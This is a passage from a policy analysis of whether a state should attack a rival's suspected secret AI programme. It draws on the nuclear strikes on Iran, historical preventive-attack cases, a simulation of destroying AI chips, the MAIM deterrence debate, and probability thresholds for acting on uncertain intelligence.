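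Israel justified the 2025 attack as self-defence. The 2026 attack had several stated aims. President Trump has long said that it was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but he also named regime change as a goal. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran and the United States had held talks in Geneva two days before the attack. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated a day later, says that negotiations were continuing and that technical discussions would take place in Vienna the following week.

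The Security Council had authorised neither attack. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan criticises how mildly other governments responded in 2026. Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and did not say whether the attack was lawful, and Australia's prime minister supported it. Khachatryan argues that by responding this way, governments endorse a theory under which any state could attack a neighbour that might become dangerous. That may read too much into their responses, since allies of the United States often avoid criticising it in public whatever they think of the law.

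Iran also had a worse record with inspectors than Iraq had in 1981. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq, the Council cited the IAEA's findings in Iraq's favour.

### What the attacks did to Iran's programme

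*Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, finds that the attacks on Iran did severe physical damage at several of the steps needed to make a bomb. They destroyed the country's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, its main plant for making uranium metal, and probably many of its 18,000 working centrifuges. Israel also killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists.

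Much of Iran's nuclear programme may have survived the June attacks. Nearly 4,000 centrifuges were not running at the time, which made them less vulnerable to the blasts. The IAEA believes much of the highly enriched uranium lies in tunnels under the bombed site at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies watch the site and are confident they would notice an attempt to dig the uranium out, but Iran may have moved some of it elsewhere before or during the bombing.

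Estimates of the delay are rough. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in November 2025 that the June strikes had set Iran back considerably, but that a country with its knowledge could rebuild. A year later Ephraim Asculai, who worked for over four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, said in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage might delay Iran by no more than another two or three years. But Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, told JNS in July 2026 that Iran had done very little nuclear work since the attacks and would need a very long time to produce a weapon. Asculai points out that without inspections it is hard to tell how fast Iran is rebuilding.

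The attacks also ended most inspections. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify Iran's stock for 17 months. By then the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, much of which inspectors had once been able to check.

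Iran told the IAEA on June 12, 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors in, but the agency cancelled the visit when Israel began its attacks. Almost a year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

Iran responded to sabotage at Natanz by starting to build a much deeper site nearby, under Pickaxe Mountain. Press reports in July 2026, based on Israeli intelligence, said that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges there, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* described satellite images of repair work at the mountain. Trump had said in 2025 that the programme was "obliterated". On November 26, he said that the United States had seen no real activity at the mountain but would "absolutely" hit it if strikes resumed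 (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

Khachatryan cites reports that a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed nearly a hundred children, and Iran's retaliation reached several neighbouring countries. It is too early to tell whether the attacks made Iran more determined to build a bomb, as the attack on Osirak probably did with Iraq, because the inspectors who might have noticed are no longer there.

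### The wider record

Kreps and Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less successful because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to having a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A would face the same trade-off between effectiveness and legality, and its evidence about B's programme would also be weakest early on.

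The sixteen attacks provide less evidence than their number suggests because many hit the same programmes. Fuhrmann's survey of the same period describes repeated attacks on the programmes of just four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. For example, the Allies attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactors several times, then sank the ferry carrying away what remained.

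Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security) that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases for it to be much more. Syria fits it well, but Iraq fits it badly because its programme was at an early stage before the 1981 raid and grew enormously afterwards.

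*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged and if the target was highly autocratic. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference. Some leaders did worry about these things, including Bush over al-Kibar, but the statistics suggest that A should not rely on fear of foreign disapproval to deter B from attacking.

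### Attacks that governments considered and did not make

The most useful comparison is with programmes that rivals feared but did not attack, the most important of which was China's. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his government considered destroying key plants with Taiwanese saboteurs or even small nuclear weapons. In July 1963, during the test-ban talks in Moscow, he had his negotiator find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop China or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

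A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. American intelligence had judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, but China carried one out on October 16. The bomb used enriched uranium instead of the plutonium American analysts had expected, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might have started a war without stopping the test.

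The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that the government had been prepared to risk a war. It instead made an agreement with North Korea that later broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. India planned to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved a strike but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. Egypt had plans in 1967 to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant.

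None of the four countries in Fuhrmann's survey whose nuclear programmes were attacked is known to have built a nuclear weapon, while all five that were not attacked did, if one counts Israel, which has never confirmed having any. Other events explain much of this difference, which weakens the case for attacking. The Allies conquered Germany, a war and years of inspections ended Iraq's programme, and Syria fell into civil war. Attackers also tend to choose targets that they can reach and that cannot retaliate strongly.

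The five countries that built the bomb have not used it in war, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. China, which Kennedy had feared, began to reconcile with the United States within eight years of its first test. North Korea is less reassuring, since it now threatens its neighbours with weapons that an attack in 1994 might have delayed. But an attack might also have caused the war that Perry was prepared to risk.

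### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fuhrmann's survey contains no successful preventive attack on a state that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but decided against it. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, but the missiles missed, and Iraq was already at war. If A is the United States and B is China, both have nuclear weapons, and B could respond to an attack in ways that Iraq and Syria could not. The history of attacks on weaker states therefore probably makes preventive action look safer than it would be for A.

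Iraq and Syria each had one site that mattered far more than the rest. Iran had several, which is partly why the United States and Israel attacked it a second time and may do so again. A large AI programme can have many data centres, some abroad and many doing ordinary commercial work. How many an attacker would need to disable depends on how the programme uses them.

Nuclear programmes also depend on physical plants and materials, which a state can't copy the way B could copy its model's weights. After Israel destroyed the larger reactor at Osirak, France declined to rebuild it, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower. Although uranium is a physical material, the states that attacked Iran lost track of enough of it for ten bombs.

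## Whether an attack would work and what could follow it

An attack could destroy every chip in B's data centre and still fail if B resumed work elsewhere a month later. To judge an attack in advance, A therefore has to decide how long a delay it wants. The delay is how much later B finishes its model than it would have without the attack. Permanent denial, in which B never finishes, is much harder to achieve because A would have to attack again whenever B rebuilt, or persuade B to give up.

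Oscar Delaney's commentary for IAPS counts sabotage as effective if it delays the target's AI development by at least six months. Whether a six-month delay would help the attacker, A, depends on how far A trails its rival, B, and how B responds. Suppose A trails B by seven months and sets B back by twelve, so that A leads by five. If B then retaliates and sets A back by ten months, A trails by five months, two fewer than before the attack.

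### A simulation of strikes on AI chips

A 2026 simulation estimates how far destroying AI chips would set back the United States or China. It starts with the "effective compute" a country needs to build a given AI system, such as a superintelligence. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it doubles when a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing power.

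The physical part of the simulation is a forecast of chip growth, and Epoch AI's data help to estimate each country's share of the chips and how that share is divided among sites. China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power. The simulation lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack because it assumes that China will lose some of its access to foreign chips. It also estimates how fast algorithms improve, which depends partly on computing power because researchers need it for experiments. The simulation then removes the chips that an attack would destroy, reruns the forecast and measures how much later the country reaches its goal.

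| Class of attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain | Data centres alone: little delay, even with 90% of the chips gone. Supply chain alone: a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only for an early attack |
| Medium | Both at once | A similar peak delay, which falls off more slowly as the attack comes later |
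| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new chips every month | Much longer delays |

Extensive attacks generally cause a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

Destroying 90% of a country's chips achieves so little because new chips arrive so quickly. Suppose B has 100 units of computing power and its total grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide additions have been growing. A destroys 90 units, and new chips keep arriving on schedule.

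| Units B needs | Time to get them without an attack | Time after losing 90 units | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 8 months | 8 months |
| 250 | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 625 | 24 months | 26 months | 2 months |

B can also make better use of the chips it has left. In the simulation, the government takes nine-tenths of the surviving chips, and of all later ones, and gives them to the leading developer to use only for research. This nearly cancels out a medium strike. Suppose B's leading developer had 20% of the country's chips and used 37% of them to serve customers, the share the simulation assumes. That would leave 12.6% of the national total for research. If A destroyed 80% of B's chips, nine-tenths of the remainder would be 18% of the original total, so the developer would have more computing for research than before the attack. If A destroyed 90%, the developer would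 have 9%.

Some attacks that hit only the supply chain leave the leading project with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. B might gain less from this if its secret programme already had first claim on the country's chips.

### What would change the estimate

The simulation assumes that B is determined to continue and will pay for it. Private investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure new data centres that a foreign power was likely to bomb. If B's government did not provide the money and cover instead, the delay would be longer. The delay would also be longer if progress in algorithms slowed sharply without large experiments, and shorter if researchers could make good progress with few chips.

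These estimates also assume that A can find and destroy 90% of B's chips. The simulation's author expects that a multi-year delay would require hitting at least several dozen targets, and that doing this to a nuclear-armed rival without causing a wider war would be enormously difficult. The estimated delays also exclude any damage from B's retaliation against A.

The author thinks such an attack would be hard for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have to hit more targets with forces less able to operate far from home. China would also hurt itself by disrupting a supply chain its own developers depend on. This is a problem for MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because the state that is behind most needs to make the threat, and on present figures that state is China.

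A is considering an attack on one secret site, which is a smaller task than the one in the simulation but might also achieve less. B could move the work to commercial data centres and resume from a saved copy of the model. Secretly corrupting the training run has a similar weakness. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about superintelligence, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training and can go back to a version from before the sabotage.

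MIRI's essay also draws on role-playing exercises with teams playing the United States and China. The teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Its author had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence because their outcomes depend heavily on the players and rules, but like the simulation, they suggest that sabotage usually only delays a project.

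### The timing problem

Cutting off the supply of chips works best early. With the same figures as before, suppose A could stop all new chips from reaching B for a year. B would finish a year late if it had 100 units and needed 625, but would lose no time if it already had all 625. An early attacker also has fewer data centres to destroy.

But early action is also the hardest to justify, as it was with nuclear programmes, because B has not yet trained anything alarming and may never do so. By the time B has a visibly powerful model, it will have installed most of the chips it needs. This trade-off between acting early and having a justification may be worse for AI, because the factories that make AI chips also supply ordinary industries, and many are in countries that have no dispute with either side.

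By contrast, destroying existing data centres causes the longest delay in the table, eight months, when B already has all the chips it needs. Waiting until B is about to finish therefore seems better, and A would also know more by then, but A can't tell when that moment has come, and once it passes B can copy the weights to other places.

In the hypothetical case, B may be only a few months from finishing, so A has already missed the best time to cut off chips. Even a huge campaign would probably gain A three years at most. A's belief that the model exists also rests on a single unchecked source, so A would be acting late without the strong evidence that might have justified waiting.

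### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The Iranian drone attacks of March 2026 are the best evidence of how badly a few cheap weapons can damage a data centre. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones hit two of Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which are designed to keep out intruders and don't protect against drones.

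Amazon became less optimistic about recovery over time. Two days after the attacks, it said recovery in the Emirates was making progress. At the end of April, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported its revised forecast. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the sites as still offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon admitting that month that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones (separate groups of data centres). The whole Bahrain region was effectively out of service. Amazon may have had little reason to rebuild quickly during a war, so the same repairs might take less time elsewhere.

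Even so, the attacks caused only local disruption to Amazon's services. The company spreads its work over many sites so that others can take over when one fails, and it told customers to move to other regions. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology quoted by AP, said losing one data centre would matter little to Amazon, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity to handle all the work. Similarly, B could permanently lose a building and still have its model if it had stored a copy elsewhere.

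The Gulf attacks are very weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to an attack on its own territory. The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had less to lose than a state at peace by hitting an American company. The targets were cloud-computing sites serving ordinary customers, and a government would probably guard a secret AI programme more heavily. Brookings notes that underground construction, air defences and jamming equipment are available but expensive, and may not stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones.

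### How an attack could escalate

Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that an attack would carry little risk of nuclear retaliation if the harm stayed below some level. Nobody knows in advance where that level is, perhaps not even the government that would have to retaliate. An attacker may also hope to hide its role in a small act of sabotage, but it could not bomb American AI sites anonymously. A therefore has to choose between the attacks it could most easily deny, which would probably do the least damage, and attacks that might cause years of delay but would be unmistakable.

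Cyberattacks aren't necessarily safe either. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than nuclear war. American leaders might also hold back from attacking China for fear of nuclear war.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. It might gladly lose its own data centres to destroy its rival's better ones, a trade Mueller compares to giving up a rook for a queen in chess. The leading state would then have to threaten something other than data centres, and that threat would be more dangerous and harder to believe.

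Leaders' beliefs about AI would affect how much risk they accepted. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which American participants considered what to do if China reached AGI first. Whether they thought being first brought a lasting advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who gave less weight to the threat to humanity than to the threat of falling behind tended to recommend action against China's progress. A government with accurate intelligence about its rival could therefore still attack because it was wrong about AI.

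### Would mutual threats make attacks less likely?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that most of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence itself. Even without MAIM, states would fear one another's secret projects and might attack on poor evidence. MAIM is meant to make this less chaotic by having governments say what they consider intolerable, start with mild sabotage, talk to each other throughout and gradually agree on inspections. A rival that continued despite these warnings would at least have made its intentions clearer.

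Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all at the RAND Corporation, expect the threats to make matters worse. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they think neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity for a moment of danger that neither could identify, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

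The two sides disagree about how precise a warning must be. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI research that runs entirely without people, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

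That example has limits, because everyone would notice if the grid went down. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the red line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat, which is the problem A has with B.

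MIRI proposes setting the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers. It would also make any attack more clearly preventive, since the target might not yet have trained anything harmful.

Researchers also disagree about whether the threat would influence B at all. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or its rival sabotages it. If the chance of successful sabotage were 60%, B would lose the project for certain by giving up but have a 40% chance of keeping it by going ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that going ahead would also force B to spend heavily on protection and face increasingly severe interference, which could be enough to deter a state that only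 mildly wanted superintelligence. A state that thought its survival depended on superintelligence would probably go ahead unless A threatened something worse than the loss of the project, and that kind of threat is the most likely to lead to war.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear red lines, visible attacks and a reliable ability to retaliate, and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong test because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They are right that A could disable B's project even if A could not survive a first strike. But their answer doesn't address the risk that B retaliates for the sabotage and the conflict escalates.

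Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In his basic version, the two countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This gives some support to the prediction that states will sabotage rival projects, but it does not support the view that they should do so.

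The prediction also depends on the payoffs. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. If each act of sabotage also carries a 5% chance of a war that lowers the saboteur's payoff by 100, its expected payoff falls by 5, and restraint is always better. Root finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse in his model, but that shared dangers, such as the loss of control over AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

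### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the question in his commentary for IAPS. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage, and breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
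3. If both of those are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication is correct even if they aren't, because each later figure assumes the earlier premises are true. If 60% were his estimate of the second premise whether or not the first was true, the product could be badly wrong, since China is much more likely to attack if it fears domination.

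The same figures imply a 42% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months, because the second premise already includes the delay. The 25% is the chance that China does so and the United States then backs down. That leaves about a 17% chance that China's sabotage works but the United States refuses to back down. The United States might then rebuild and carry on, or retaliate and start a larger war.

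These are one analyst's judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce their product from 25% to 15%. Delaney adds that the argument applies to other pairs of rivals, and that Russia might have more reason than China to attack because it has less hope of competing in AI.

### Alternatives to an attack

An attack on B is necessary only if nothing less harmful would give A enough protection. Some of the alternatives would help A even if its suspicions about B were wrong.

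The resilience strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call "AGI Rideout" is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its great advantage over an attack is that A does not need to know whether B's secret model exists.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither side should face a sudden choice between attack and subjugation. If he is wrong, promises made in calmer times might not hold. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold, at which a state saw strategic defeat approaching, could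 change how both sides behave.

His plan could also increase the suspicion it is meant to reduce, because he suggests that a state hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure to discourage attacks. If B did that, A might think B was running the kind of secret programme A feared.

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI. It can protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten a response severe enough that attacking would not be worthwhile, or offer reassurance and rewards that make peace more attractive. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the state has left exposed. Threats work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Reassurance is slow because rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

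The approaches can also interfere with each other. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Mueller favours measures that create few of these conflicts, such as backup capacity and better ways to identify attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja are more wary of protection because they think heavily fortifying an AI project could itself look like a drastic escalation. Mueller's position seems better for ordinary precautions, because spare data centres threaten nobody by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger point about a large underground site that B refuses to explain.

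| A's choice | If B's secret model does not exist | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A has harmed B for nothing and may have started a war | B rebuilds quickly or retaliates |
| AGI Rideout | A has paid for defences that may be useful anyway | B's advantage is too large to withstand |
| Mutual restraint | A has given up an attack that it did not need | B breaks its promise, or the balance of power shifts suddenly |
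| Threat to retaliate if B uses its model for aggression | A has lost little | B hides its part in an attack or disables A's forces |

A can try the alternatives first and still attack later, whereas after an attack it would struggle to persuade B that it believed in restraint. But B may finish its model and copy it while A tries them. That would be a serious setback for A if the model gave B a decisive and permanent lead. If it gave B only a temporary advantage in cyberattacks, A would probably do better to use the remaining months to protect its networks.

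## How much certainty is enough to act

A's analysts think it more likely than not that B is training a powerful model in secret. Whether that is likely enough to justify an attack depends on how they reached their estimate and on what A stands to gain or lose. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

### From an indicator to a probability

Suppose that before A sees anything suspicious, the chance that a rival like B has a dangerous covert programme is 5%. A then notices an indicator, such as chip purchases that B's companies cannot explain. This indicator appears in 80% of cases where the rival has such a programme and 10% of cases where it does not.

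Given the indicator, the chance that B has a covert programme is only about 30%. Out of 1,000 rivals like B, 50 would have a programme, and 40 of those would show the indicator. Of the 950 without a programme, 95 would show it too. So 40 of the 135 rivals that show the indicator have a programme. A second, independent indicator of the same quality raises the chance to about 77%.

| What A has found | Rivals with a programme | Innocent rivals | Chance that B has one |
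|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two independent indicators | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| One indicator, after looking for both | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |

The last row shows why A also has to count its failed searches. A failed search is weaker evidence that B has no programme if B is good at hiding things, because even a real programme would then often leave no trace.

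The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If it is 1% instead of 5%, two indicators raise the chance to only 39%. If it is 20%, they raise it to 94%. Nobody has a record of past covert AI programmes that would show which figure is right. Friedman's *War and Chance* says the central difficulty in assessing uncertainty in international politics is that the most important judgements also tend to be the most subjective. A should therefore repeat the calculation with several starting figures and see whether its decision changes.

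### When two reports count as one

Suppose an official in B tells the same story to two of A's allies, and each ally passes it on to A. If the official is wrong, both reports are wrong. The second report would reach A in all 135 cases that produced the first, so the chance stays at 30%. An analyst who did not know the reports shared a source would put it at 77%.

Evidence from different sources can also share an innocent cause. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. That service would also need large buildings and a lot of electricity, so purchase records, satellite images and power data could all look alarming for the same harmless reason. If, among cases that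 had already shown the first indicator, the second appeared in 60% of the innocent ones and 90% of the guilty ones, the two together would put the probability of guilt at only 39%.

Chinese analysts could make a similar mistake about American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore take a company's secret project as evidence of a government one.

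Selective reporting also misleads ministers. If A's analysts check 20 independent indicators and each appears in 10% of innocent cases, an innocent rival has a 61% chance of showing at least two. A minister who hears only about those two will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

### The threshold for acting

A simple rule is that A should act only if p × s × L is greater than C, where:

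- p is the chance that the programme is real
- s is the chance that action averts the harm
- L is the harm to expect from a real programme if nobody stops it
- C is the cost of acting, which A pays even if the alarm is false.

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the lowest p at which A should act. If C is 20, L is 100 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. A would need two independent indicators to reach it. If the starting probability were 1%, two would leave A just short.

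If s is only 0.15, the threshold is 20 ÷ 15, or 133%, so A would do better to leave the site alone even if B fully confessed. Sabotage and strikes usually only delay a programme, so a government that focuses only on proving that the programme exists may be neglecting the more important question of whether an attack would achieve enough.

L is also easy to exaggerate by ignoring the chance that a real programme never harms A. Suppose domination by B counts as 100 and a real programme would lead to it 24% of the time, as in the earlier example of the fait accompli argument. L is then 24, and with s at 0.5 the threshold is 167%. Defences also reduce L. If A could halve the harm from 100 to 50 by protecting its networks, an attack would need 80% certainty instead of 40%.

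The rule also applies when time is short. With one indicator, A might wait for a second. If B disperses its chips and copies its model in the meantime, reducing s from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%, and even two indicators are no longer enough. A may then have missed its chance, but it still should not have attacked at 30%, because on these numbers the attack would have cost 20 to avert an expected harm of 15.

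### When survival is said to be at stake

Advocates of an attack may say that L is the survival of the state or of humanity. If L is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to 4%. That is below the 5% starting figure, so A should attack before it has any evidence. If L is a million, the threshold is 0.004%, and A should attack nearly every rival with a large data centre.

These results are absurd because C has stayed at 20 while L has grown enormously. If B has nuclear weapons, an attack might start a war that destroys A. Suppose the chance of this is 5%, and A counts its destruction as a loss of a million whatever the cause. C is then about 50,000, and the threshold is 10% if s is 0.5 and 33% if s is 0.15. If a real programme would have only a 10% chance of destroying A, the threshold with s at 0.5 rises to just over 100%.

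The size of the catastrophe now makes almost no difference, because it appears on both sides. A has to compare the chance that an attack prevents a catastrophe with the chance that it causes one.

Someone who fears human extinction could reply that a nuclear war would leave survivors, so L is still much larger than C. This is the best argument for a very low threshold, and Eliezer Yudkowsky must be relying on something like it in his view, quoted by MIRI, that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But the argument works only if s is high as well as L. MIRI identifies as a key assumption that states can monitor AI progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans. A strike that delays B by a year saves humanity only if the world uses that year to make AI safe or agree to stop. If A continues its own programme and that is just as dangerous, s may be close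 to zero.

Leaders may still accept very large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless as hard to imagine, but argues that states might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. It cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, when the United States ran such a risk over Soviet missiles. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later said that the odds of war had seemed to him between one in three and even.

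### Precautionary reasoning

A government that cannot estimate these probabilities may appeal to precaution instead. The precautionary principle, best known from environmental and health policy, favours acting against a possible catastrophe before there is proof of it. David Runciman, in the London Review of Books (2004), interpreted British prime minister Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq as an argument of this kind. On this reasoning, the burden of proof lies with those who play down the danger, even if the risk is quite small.

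Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, found the same reasoning in the American security strategy of 2002. The strategy required "rogue" states to show they had no weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cells, or face possible attack. This is hard for an innocent state to do, and it would be harder still with AI, because B could open every known data centre without proving it had no others.

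The main objection to the precautionary argument is that an attack can also cause a catastrophe, so a principle of avoiding catastrophic risks favours neither attacking nor holding back. Stern and Wiener think governments should compare all the risks an intervention would reduce with all those it would increase. They also urge that precautionary security measures be reviewed before they are adopted, as health and environmental rules already are.

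Supporters of an attack can answer that ignorance affects both options, since A also does not know what will happen if it does nothing. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, calls this symmetry only apparent. He thinks states should follow a rule against preventive war because they know little and tend to overestimate their own capabilities. Overconfidence makes A too willing to act. If A believes that s is 0.5 when it is really 0.25, it will act at 40% certainty when it should wait for 80%.

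Precaution makes more sense for measures that are cheap and harm nobody if the alarm is false. Suppose protecting A's power grid costs 1 and has a 30% chance of averting a harm of 100. The threshold is about 3%, and A should start work even before it sees an indicator. But a low threshold for attack would be dangerous if both sides adopted it, because each would have a reason to attack first.

### Why B's choice depends on A's

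The rule treats p as a fact for A to discover, but B decides whether to have a programme partly by predicting what A will do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds a theory of preventive war around this. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to invest in military strength, which other states can deter. Earlier theories mostly treated shifts in power as happening by themselves, like economic growth.

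If A could see everything B did, there would be no war, as long as A would avert more harm by attacking than it would lose. B would know that A would attack if B started to build, so B would not start, and A would have no reason to attack. With s at 0.5, A would avert a harm of 50 and lose 20, so B should take the threat seriously. With s at 0.15, A would avert only 15, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so B could build in full view.

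Secrecy removes this protection. B may be tempted to finish in secret before A can stop it. A knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

No simple policy solves A's problem. If A never attacked on suspicion, B could build in secret without fear, but if A always did, B might decide that building was pointless. Most of the rivals A suspected would then be innocent, and A would have little reason to attack them. The likely outcome is therefore that B sometimes builds, A sometimes attacks on suspicion, and some attacks hit innocent states. These mistaken wars can happen even if both governments reason well. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

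Uncertainty can also make war less likely. In the earlier example of A and B fighting over a prize, A knew exactly how far its power would fall. *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes instead that states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and it finds that models that ignore this predict too much war. The two results are compatible because A has less reason to attack if it doesn't know how much power AI will bring, but more reason if it knows that a successful programme would be decisive and can't tell whether B has one.

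### How better intelligence changes the game

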